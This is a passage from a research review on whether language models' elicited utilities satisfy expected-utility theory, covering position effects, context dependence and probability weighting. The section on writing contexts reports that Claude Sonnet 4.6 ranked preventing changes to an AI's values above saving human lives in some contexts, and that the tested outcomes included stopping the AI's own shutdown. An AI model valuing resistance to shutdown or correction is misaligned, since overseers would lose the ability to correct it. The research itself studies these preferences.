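Transitivity has the most support. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sets. A model choosing at random would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three options are cycles. But transitivity guarantees only an order, and the check on predicted choices also tests only order, since it measures how often the option the model usually chose ranks higher on the fitted scale.

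In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms by giving several families of language models a set of decision problems and measuring the proportion of decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that generated "thinking" text before answering did consistently better than models that answered at once, across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and they estimated utilities only for one small model, Qwen3-4B, with thinking switched on.

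The summary score combines the axioms, so a model could become more transitive and score higher while still violating independence. For lotteries, the independence score would be the most informative, because any fitted scale is complete and transitive anyway.

The finding also seems to conflict with the result of the lottery test, in which models had to answer with a single letter. The two results may be compatible, since a Thurstonian fit treats inconsistent answers as noise around a stable utility, whereas an axiom test counts every violation. But if reasoning first changes how a model handles lotteries, utilities elicited from immediate answers may not describe the model when it reasons.

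Tak and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B choose between sure amounts of money and a chance of a larger gain. With thinking on, it switched abruptly from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. Its fitted utility for gains was nearly linear, so it was close to risk neutral about money. This satisfies expected utility theory, but a model can achieve it by multiplying the probability and payoff given in the question. It can't do this for a 30% chance of a kayak or of a cure for a disease, because it has to supply the utilities itself. Success with money therefore doesn't establish that elicited utilities for other outcomes average correctly.

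### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster ran six diagnostics on twelve models. The models answered with one letter, without thinking first. Each option was an investment with an expected annual return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer from the logits for open-weight models, and mostly estimated it from repeated answers for the others.

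- **Completeness:** how much of the probability falls on the permitted letters.
- **Reflexivity:** whether "A" and "B" are equally likely when both label the same investment.
- **Monotonicity:** whether the model favours an investment with a higher return and lower risk.
- **Transitivity:** whether a preference for A over B and for B over C goes with a preference for A over C.
- **Continuity:** whether, as one investment gradually improves from worse than a second to better than it, the model's preference passes through indifference.
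- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether the odds between two investments stay the same when the menu also includes a third that is plainly worse than both.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for all except Llama 3.1 (70B), which put about a quarter of its probability on something other than the permitted letters. The table gives the results for the remaining three diagnostics, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

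| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
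| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The transitivity scores count only cases where the model prefers A to B and B to C, so random choices would score 0.5. Even Claude 4.5 Haiku scores well above that.

The scores for irrelevant alternatives are easier to interpret as changes in odds. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 to a factor of about 15. On a Bradley–Terry scale, a factor of 15 changes the gap between two options by 2.7 units, and a gap of 3 already means that the better option wins 95% of the time. An option that nobody should choose can therefore greatly change the distances we need for averaging.

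Despite its name, this diagnostic doesn't test von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster add a third investment to the menu, whereas the axiom concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third, which becomes a possible result of both. A model could therefore fail one test and pass the other. Their continuity test also differs from the continuity axiom, because it changes an investment's return and risk instead of the probabilities in a mixture.

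The investments do provide indirect evidence about expected utility. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return and R is the expected *square* of the return. V is the expected utility of a return x whose utility is x − βx², so β measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse. For the seven open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps.

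Risk aversion varied widely, from a β of 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Under the formula, an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is equivalent to a sure return of about 7% for Qwen and a sure loss of about 1.4% for Ministral.

A curved utility function fits these choices well, but other formulas that increase with return and decrease with risk might fit about as well. The menus also gave only the mean and standard deviation, not the possible returns and their probabilities, so the models never had to average over a list of outcomes.

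### How position effects distort distances

Most reflexivity scores were close to zero. GPT-4o's score of 0.009 means that it chose the same letter more than 99% of the time when the two investments were identical. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model loses nothing by doing this when the options are the same. But most information about the distances between utilities comes from close pairs, because when a model chooses one option every time, its choices don't show how strongly it prefers that option. The sampling procedure in the lottery test deliberately favours close pairs.

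Mazeika and colleagues interpret position effects as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 case into a 50% preference, and across many models this averaging helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices.

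The same answers would arise if the model had a definite preference at $3,000 but gave a larger bonus to whichever option came first. For example, if the log-odds of answering "A" equal the utility of option A minus that of option B, plus a bonus of 4, an option that is better by 1 wins 99.3% of the time when it comes first and 4.7% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which a Bradley–Terry fit converts into a utility difference of 0.08 rather than 1.

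For an option that is better by 6, the average is 94% and the fitted difference is 2.8. This gap is six times as large as the first, but the fit makes it about 34 times as large. A Thurstonian fit to the same averages would also shrink small differences far more than large ones, so even a model that averaged utilities perfectly could appear to violate the expected-utility property.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging log-odds instead of frequencies. In the example, the log-odds of answering "A" are 5 when the better option comes first and 3 when it comes second. Half the difference is 1, the correct gap. The correction requires the same bonus in both orders and accurate probabilities, which are hard to estimate from ten answers when a model almost always gives the same one. Rerunning the lottery test with corrected log-odds on open-weight models would show how much of the error comes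 from position.

### Different questions, different numbers

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether one utility scale could account for a model's answers to different kinds of question. They described a customer's preferences to a model and then asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. In others, they described two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

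The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose the model's answers put the most the customer would pay at $300 for a flight that costs $220, and at $420 for a flight that costs $360. The first flight then costs $80 less than the customer would pay and the second $60 less, so the second should need to be $20 cheaper to be as good a deal as the first. If the model gives a different amount when asked directly how much cheaper the second flight would need to be, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

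Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times to separate persistent disagreement from noise. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of product type and customer description. For five models, no set of values fitted the average answers in any of the nine groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set of values fitted in four of the groups.

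The disagreement was larger for hotels than for flights and apartments. After fitting the best possible values, the typical remaining error was between 18.9% and 44.9% of the listed prices for hotels, compared with between 1.6% and 6.1% for flights and apartments. The direct comparison and the two separate valuations differed reliably in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. They reliably favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5% of cases.

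They also compared each model's direct answer about a change with the sum of its answers about smaller steps. If moving from offer A to offer B is worth $10 and moving from B to C is worth $15, then moving from A to C should be worth $25. Between 6% and 69% of these comparisons failed, depending on the model. In a small extra test with four routes, every model had larger errors when the change was divided into 8 or 16 steps than when it was divided into two. An elicited utility scale depends on this kind of addition, because researchers can only measure the distance between very unequal outcomes by adding up the steps between them.

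Defenders of the lottery test can reply that these models were estimating someone else's willingness to pay, in dollars, and that a model that estimates badly may still have consistent preferences of its own. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at every price. With enough repetitions, a statistical test will detect even trivial disagreements, and an error of 2% on apartments would rarely matter. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that people give inconsistent answers too, and they had no human answers for comparison. Still, the hotel results are hard to dismiss as trivial. They are a reason not to take the utilities of outcomes from one kind of question and the utility of a lottery from another.

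### The same outcomes in different contexts

Even with one kind of question, the surrounding task can change a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave strongly correlated utilities across seven languages, different option labels, small changes in punctuation and phrasing, and prompts that began with unrelated software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that these changes are superficial. They asked models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the models' answers to the question alone.

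The researchers used five models and 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, receiving or owing money, and stopping the AI's own shutdown. Each model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose. In each context, every pair of outcomes appeared ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. They then fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero on each.

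The order of outcomes was stable overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means an identical order. Still, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above six of these seven when the task was a school essay, above two when it was a video script, and above none in the other contexts.

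The distances between utilities changed more than their order. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other and compared this ratio across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

These ratios determine which lotteries an expected-utility maximiser would accept. Suppose "no change" has utility 0, a small benefit 1 and a large benefit 5. The agent would give up the small benefit for any chance above 20% of the large one. If the ratio between the two utilities changed by a factor of 2.47, that threshold could rise from 20% to 49%. The same model might therefore accept a 30% chance while writing a news article and refuse it while writing a school essay.

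The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and sampling noise alone would raise it above 1. The typical change between two contexts was a factor of about 1.55. But in a parallel experiment where Llama 3.3 (70B) compared countries, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

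The expected-utility property could still hold even if all of this is true. A model might have different utilities in each context but always weight them correctly by probability, just as a person may value the same outcomes differently as a parent and as a manager. Trhlik and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they didn't test lotteries. If it is true, we couldn't use utilities elicited with a bare question to predict which gambles a model would recommend in a news article. A context can also change what the question is about. A model writing a video script speaks for the person who will read it aloud, so the differences between contexts may reflect the model's guess about that person.

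### Do the utilities predict behaviour?

Utilities would be a more convincing measure of what a model values if they predicted something other than more choices of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether they do in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using seven models. They first elicited utilities for four sets of outcomes: policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across the 28 combinations of model and set, and at least 88.9% in each.

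They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two resulting texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

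Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal for effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better text 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor.

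The competition is a lottery, since a better entry only raises the chance of winning. An agent that maximised expected utility would work harder for a more valuable prize if effort had some disutility. If effort had none, the agent would do its best for any prize it wanted, and an appeal for effort would not improve its entry. The results therefore don't fit an agent that writes to maximise the elicited utilities.

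These results fit better with a model that ranks outcomes when asked to and otherwise follows instructions. The models may also have treated the prize as fictional, or assumed that their entries had no real effect on the result. The prizes within a set may have differed too little to matter, since even the less valued ones saved lives. The harmful prizes did change the quality of the writing, which suggests that the models paid some attention to what winning would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those prizes because models had probably learned to reject them in training.

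Mazeika and colleagues report contrary evidence. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest elicited utility. The largest models gave that answer more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is a choice between outcomes, with no uncertainty about whether the painting will survive.

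## Do models give small and large probabilities their stated weight?

People tend to treat a 1% chance as if it were several per cent, and a 99% chance as if it were closer to 90%. If language models do the same, the utilities that researchers fit to their choices will be most misleading about rare disasters and long shots. Recent models value even-odds gambles over abstract tokens at almost exactly their expected value. Evidence is much scarcer for chances near 0 or 1, and some of it suggests that models calculate the answer to one question but give a familiar answer to the next.

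### Weighting functions

With decision weights in place of probabilities, a lottery that offers one prize and otherwise nothing is worth w(p) multiplied by the utility of the prize. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this function in 1992:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

When φ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When φ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated φ at 0.61 for gains, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.055. An agent with this curve, whose utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, would value a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people as highly as saving 55 for certain, even though the expected value is 10 lives. A researcher who assumed expected utility would conclude from this that the agent values saving 1,000 people as much as 5,500 separate lives.

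Drazen Prelec proposed another function in 1998, the one that Tung and colleagues gave their simulated raters:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

The parameters of the two functions work in the same direction but aren't interchangeable. With a value of 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5% on the 1992 curve and about 8% on Prelec's.

When both outcomes are gains, cumulative prospect theory applies the weight only to the extra utility of the better outcome over the worse one. The lottery is worth v(y) + w(p)(v(x) − v(y)), where v is utility, x is the better outcome and y is the worse.

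### Separating weighting from a curved utility

Researchers usually measure a weighting function by finding certainty equivalents at many probabilities. The table shows them for two imaginary agents who are offered a chance to win $100. One has a square-root utility for money and uses the stated probabilities. The other values every dollar equally but weights probabilities by the 1992 curve with φ at 0.61.

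| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Square-root utility | Human-like weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $0.01 | $5.50 |
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $18.60 |
| 50% | $50 | $25 | $42.10 |
| 90% | $90 | $81 | $71.20 |
| 99% | $99 | $98 | $91.20 |

The square-root agent values every lottery below its expected value. The other agent overvalues unlikely prizes and undervalues likely ones. At 50% both look risk averse, so testing only at that probability can't distinguish them.

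Even the whole table can't establish that an agent weights probabilities, because an oddly shaped utility function could produce the last column without any weighting. With $0 at 0 and $100 at 1, that function would assign 0.1 to $18.60, 0.5 to $42.10 and 0.9 to $71.20. A 20% chance of $42.10 would then have an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it should be worth $18.60, but the agent with human-like weights would value it at only about $11. Researchers therefore have to vary the prizes as well as the probabilities to distinguish the two explanations.

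### Estimates for GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used this method in 56 settings covering gains, losses and mixtures of the two, and asked each question 100 times. They first checked whether each model switched consistently between the sure amount and the gamble. A model would fail if it chose a sure $40 over a gamble but chose the same gamble over a sure $50. Only two of the nine models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed, so the other seven had no certainty equivalents worth fitting.

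Ross and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities for gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do, giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable than GPT-4 with losses and sometimes chose against its own stated strategy, so some of the apparent distortion may be error.

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for the same model. The researchers showed each model two lists of 14 choices between lotteries over gains. In one list, option A always gave a 30% chance of 20 and a 70% chance of 5. Option B gave a 10% chance of a prize that rose from 34 to 850 down the list, and otherwise 2. The other list used chances of 90% and 70%. The model had to name the last row at which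 it would still take A, without explaining. The researchers calculated Prelec's α and a curvature parameter for utility from the two rows, and repeated the procedure 300 times per model.

The table gives their average α and the weights it implies. The lists contained no probability below 10%, so the weights for a 1% chance are extrapolations along Prelec's curve.

| Subject | α | Weight of 1% | Weight of 10% | Weight of 90% |
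|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.18 | 0.2% | 7% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 | 2.2% | 13% | 87% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 4.1% | 15% | 84% |
| Human sample | 0.69 | 5.7% | 17% | 81% |

Jia and colleagues write in their abstract that the models tend to overweight small probabilities, as people do. This is true of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but GPT-4 Turbo underweighted them. On GPT-4 Turbo's average weighting curve, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people would be worth about as much as saving two people for certain.

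These numbers are weak evidence because two rows determine two parameters exactly, so the procedure returns a weighting function for any pair of answers, including careless ones. A model that named row 7 in both lists just because it is in the middle would get an α of about 0.7, almost the same as the human average. A model that maximised expected value would also name row 7 in one list, so only the other list, where it would name row 1, distinguishes the two models. The rows in that list differ by a few units of prize money.

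The estimated distortion also reversed direction when the researchers told the models to consider a person of a given age, sex, education, marital status and area. GPT-4 Turbo's α fell from 1.18 to 0.85, which roughly doubled the weight of a 10% chance. Gemini's rose from 0.88 to 1.22, which roughly halved it. If describing a person can change the estimates this much, the baseline figures are probably weak evidence of a fixed way of handling probability. For GPT-4 Turbo's gains, the finding of no distortion seems the more trustworthy of the two because it rests on many more settings.

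A third line of work concerns where the human curve comes from. People who weight probabilities in the usual way show a *fourfold pattern*: they gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses, and play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. The economist Ryan Oprea found that people show this pattern even in questions with no risk, where they only have to calculate a fixed sum from the same kind of numbers. He concluded that the pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran a version of the experiment on five language models and reported suggestive support for his explanation. If Oprea is right, a model that multiplies probabilities and payoffs correctly should not show the human pattern, even if no one trained it to handle risk differently.

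### Even odds across model generations

The most detailed study of recent models is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The researchers offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing). The tokens had no use outside the game. The researchers presented each sure amount 50 times and defined the certainty equivalent as the sure amount the model would choose half the time.

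The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. A risk-neutral model that breaks ties in favour of the sure amount would always gamble against a sure 9 and always accept a sure 10, giving it a fitted certainty equivalent of 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less regularly, with one falling from 8.97 to 7.06 over several generations and another rising from 7.23 to 10.02 in just one. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

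On the 1992 curve, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42. With a linear utility for tokens, that would value the gamble at 8.4 tokens, so scores near 9.5 are evidence against a human-like weight on a 50% chance. GPT-4.1's score is consistent with either a weight of 0.38 and linear utility, or the stated probability and a utility equal to tokens raised to the power 0.71.

Mikaelson and colleagues also measured how much the certainty equivalent moved when they changed details that shouldn't matter. They changed the order of the options, the required answer format, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or separately. They reworded the prompt in 37 ways, for instance as legalese or as a game show, and tried 31 versions of an added sentence, such as one saying it was a Tuesday. The table gives the results in tokens. "Repeats" is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent for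 an unchanged prompt, and the other rows give the largest difference between versions. For rewordings and added sentences, the researchers left out the most variable fifth.

| What changed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.312 |
| Layout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Added sentence | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.907 |
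| Rewording | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.860 |
| Answer format | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.431 |

These figures measure variation, so a larger figure means a less stable model. The researchers describe Claude Opus 5 as much more stable than the others, but their table shows it is the least stable of the four. On a linear scale from 0 to 20 tokens, its shift of 1.459 tokens between layouts equals a change of 0.07 in the weight of a 50% chance. That is nearly the full difference between the stated probability of 0.50 and the human-like weight of 0.42.

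### Why newer models come closer to expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are both steadier and closer to risk neutrality because they calculate the expected value and choose accordingly, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. As evidence, they point out that the earlier GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they reasoned in writing before answering. Both conditions make the comparison easier to calculate.

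The researchers' own analysis of written reasoning qualifies this explanation. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other language models classify 13,538 answers in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but then let some feature of the story override it. When GPT models chose the option with the higher expected value, the share of answers that never engaged with the story rose from 35% in the older model to 93% in the newer one. The newer models therefore differed more in how they used the calculation than in whether they could do it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what produces an answer.

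They also found stable answers that were far from expected value. In scenarios where a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closure, models avoided the risk almost regardless of wording. The models' answers shifted by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. Where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity of something, risk-averse answers shifted by 0.15 to 0.24. Any single clear rule, including maximising expected value, can produce stable answers.

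### More caution at higher stakes

A model that always followed expected value would be risk neutral about millions of dollars as well as about tokens. To test this, the researchers used dollar gambles with a 50% chance of half the expected value and a 50% chance of one and a half times that value. For an expected value of $1,000, the outcomes were $500 and $1,500. The expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million, and each gamble was compared with 41 sure amounts. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

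| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so failure to calculate it doesn't explain the larger models' caution.

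Probability weighting alone can't explain the rise. With a linear utility and a weight of 0.42 on the better outcome, the gamble would be worth 0.5 + 0.42 = 92% of its expected value. That 8% shortfall matches GPT-5.6 Sol's at $10 million, but the weight would produce the same shortfall at $10.

A curved utility can explain this rising caution if the chooser already owns something. Someone with $100,000 in savings and a logarithmic utility for total wealth would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble and about 13% to avoid the $10 million one. The prompt mentions no savings, so the models may be reproducing how people talk about large sums. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this, and also that later training may have taught models to be more careful when more is at stake. Under either explanation, models can become more cautious as stakes rise and still use the 50% chance correctly.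 But because their caution rises, a utility scale measured on $10 gambles would give the wrong answer for a pension fund.

### When the printed number is not the utility

The benchmark also puts the gamble into thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. In one, a teachers' pension fund chooses between a sure return and an investment with equal chances of returning 12% and 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 chose a sure 6% over this gamble, whose average is 7%. It noted the higher average but argued that a shortfall would hurt retirees who couldn't make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse about the pension fund, but close to risk neutral in almost all the other scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen.

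In another scenario, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the certain 14, saying that it shouldn't maximise autonomy. Probability weighting can't plausibly explain this choice, because if utility rose in proportion to the number of decisions, Opus 5 would have to give the 50% chance of 80 a weight below 6%. A more natural reading is that it didn't regard 80 independent decisions as better than 14, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

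Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to maximise the number of decisions. Given a choice between a sure 34 decisions and a gamble, it calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. As with Qwen3-4B's choices about money, the model may only be multiplying the numbers in the question, so this choice is not clear evidence of consistent utilities.

Changing who receives the tokens had a similar effect. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for the original 20-token gamble was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. If these differences reflected probability weighting, Kimi K3 would be giving the same coin a weight of 0.48 for itself and 0.39 for someone else. The model more likely predicts that people are risk averse and chooses accordingly. A utility scale fitted to the pooled answers would not accurately describe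 either set.

The researchers couldn't fit a profile for Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so many questions. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Because the refusals depended so much on order, they probably don't reflect a preference about the gamble.

### What a 50% chance cannot reveal

Every gamble in the benchmark has even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that cases with a very small chance of an extreme outcome may matter most for safety.

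The limit is more serious than it may appear, because a weighting function can be exactly right at one half and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose the 1992 formula lost its outer exponent:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)

With φ at 0.61, a 50% chance has a weight of exactly 50%, but a 1% chance has a weight of 5.7% and a 99% chance has a weight of 94.3%. An agent with this curve and a linear utility would value the 20-token gamble at 10 tokens, as a risk-neutral model would, but it would value a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people as much as saving 57 people for certain.

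If newer models multiply probabilities by payoffs, they should handle 1% of 1,000 as easily as 50% of 20. This prediction follows from the researchers' explanation, but their gambles don't test it.

### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game involves very small probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, because a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4 and a 1/8 chance of $8 each contribute $1. The expected value is therefore infinite, but people typically offer only a few dollars to play. A logarithmic utility for the prize, for example, makes the game worth $4.

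In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Most models had to reply with a number without a separate reasoning stage. Twenty-six models gave a finite amount at a sampling temperature of 0.7, and the median bid was $10. Twenty-five did so at temperature 0, and the median was $20. Taken alone, these bids suggest that the models are cautious and have a curved utility for money.

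The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if heads never came up. The two games pay the same if heads appears within 20 tosses, and otherwise the original pays at least twice as much. Nobody who prefers more money to less should therefore bid more for the shorter game than for the original. The shorter game's expected value is $21, and most of the models bid exactly that.

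Huang and colleagues placed 26 of the 28 models, run at temperature 0.7, in a category for the shorter game that consists of bids of exactly $21 and a few impossible or infinite bids. The median bid for the original game was $10, so at least 11 models must have bid $10 or less for it and fallen into this category for the shorter game, which is worse. No utility function that increases with money allows a model to value the shorter game above the original. Probability weighting doesn't allow this either, because cumulative prospect theory also never ranks a lottery above one that is at least as good in every case.

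The common defence of low bids in the original game, that no one could pay the largest prizes, doesn't justify these models' bids. If the bank can pay at most about $1 million, the original game becomes identical to the shorter one, so the two bids should be equal.

The $21 bids are also informative about how models weight small probabilities. Games that last more than ten tosses have a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000, but they contribute $11 of the $21. An agent that ignored them would bid $10. An agent with a linear utility and human-like weights on the 1992 curve would bid roughly $700, because the curve greatly inflates the chances of the largest prizes. A bid of exactly $21 gives these remote chances their stated weight. On its own, it would be good evidence that models neither neglect nor exaggerate rare outcomes.

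But the same models' answers to the original game don't fit that valuation. An agent that ignored anything beyond ten tosses might bid $10 for the original game, but it would then bid the same for the shorter one. More likely, models calculate when a question has a convenient finite answer. The original game has no such answer, so they give the familiar reply to a famous puzzle, which is a small sum of money. Huang and colleagues didn't establish this cause, and they mention learned conventions about reasonable answers as only one possibility.

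Asking for the expected value first didn't remove the conflict. In the original game, 23 of the 28 models still gave a finite bid, with medians of $10 and $20 at the two temperatures. In the shorter game, 25 still fell into the $21 bid category. The researchers excluded any model that couldn't work out the original game's expected value.

In other variants, some models also bid the limit set by the question. Models given $10,000 and 100 plays at the same price could afford at most $100 a play, and about half of them bid the full $100. Beginning the question with "Imagine you are a human" lowered some bids, but at temperature 0, 65% of the response patterns stayed in the same category.

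## Do models overvalue certainty?

The certainty effect occurs when people choose a smaller sure amount over a gamble, but take what is in effect the same gamble once neither option is certain. Many people do this. An estimator that showed this effect would score a treatment that always works too far above one that nearly always does. At least one early chatbot model clearly behaved this way. The evidence for most other models could also be explained by noise or ordinary risk aversion, and there seem to be no published results from a proper test on current frontier models.

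### Pairs of choices that no utility function fits

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. They then divided both probabilities by four. Given a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. These two choices form a *common-ratio* pair, because both probabilities shrink in the same ratio.

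If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the two majority choices require:

- u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)
- 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

Neither choice violates expected utility theory by itself. If a person's utility is the square root of the amount won, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 50.6, so taking the sure amount is consistent. But that person should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 (13.7) to the 20% chance of 4,000 (12.6).

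The economist Maurice Allais posed an older problem of this kind. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) describes it with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. It is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
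| 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2, and option 4 to option 3. These two choices form a *common-consequence* pair. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under options 1 and 2, and the same under options 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between options 3 and 4 is identical to the choice between options 1 and 2. Preferring option 1 requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring option 4 requires the opposite.

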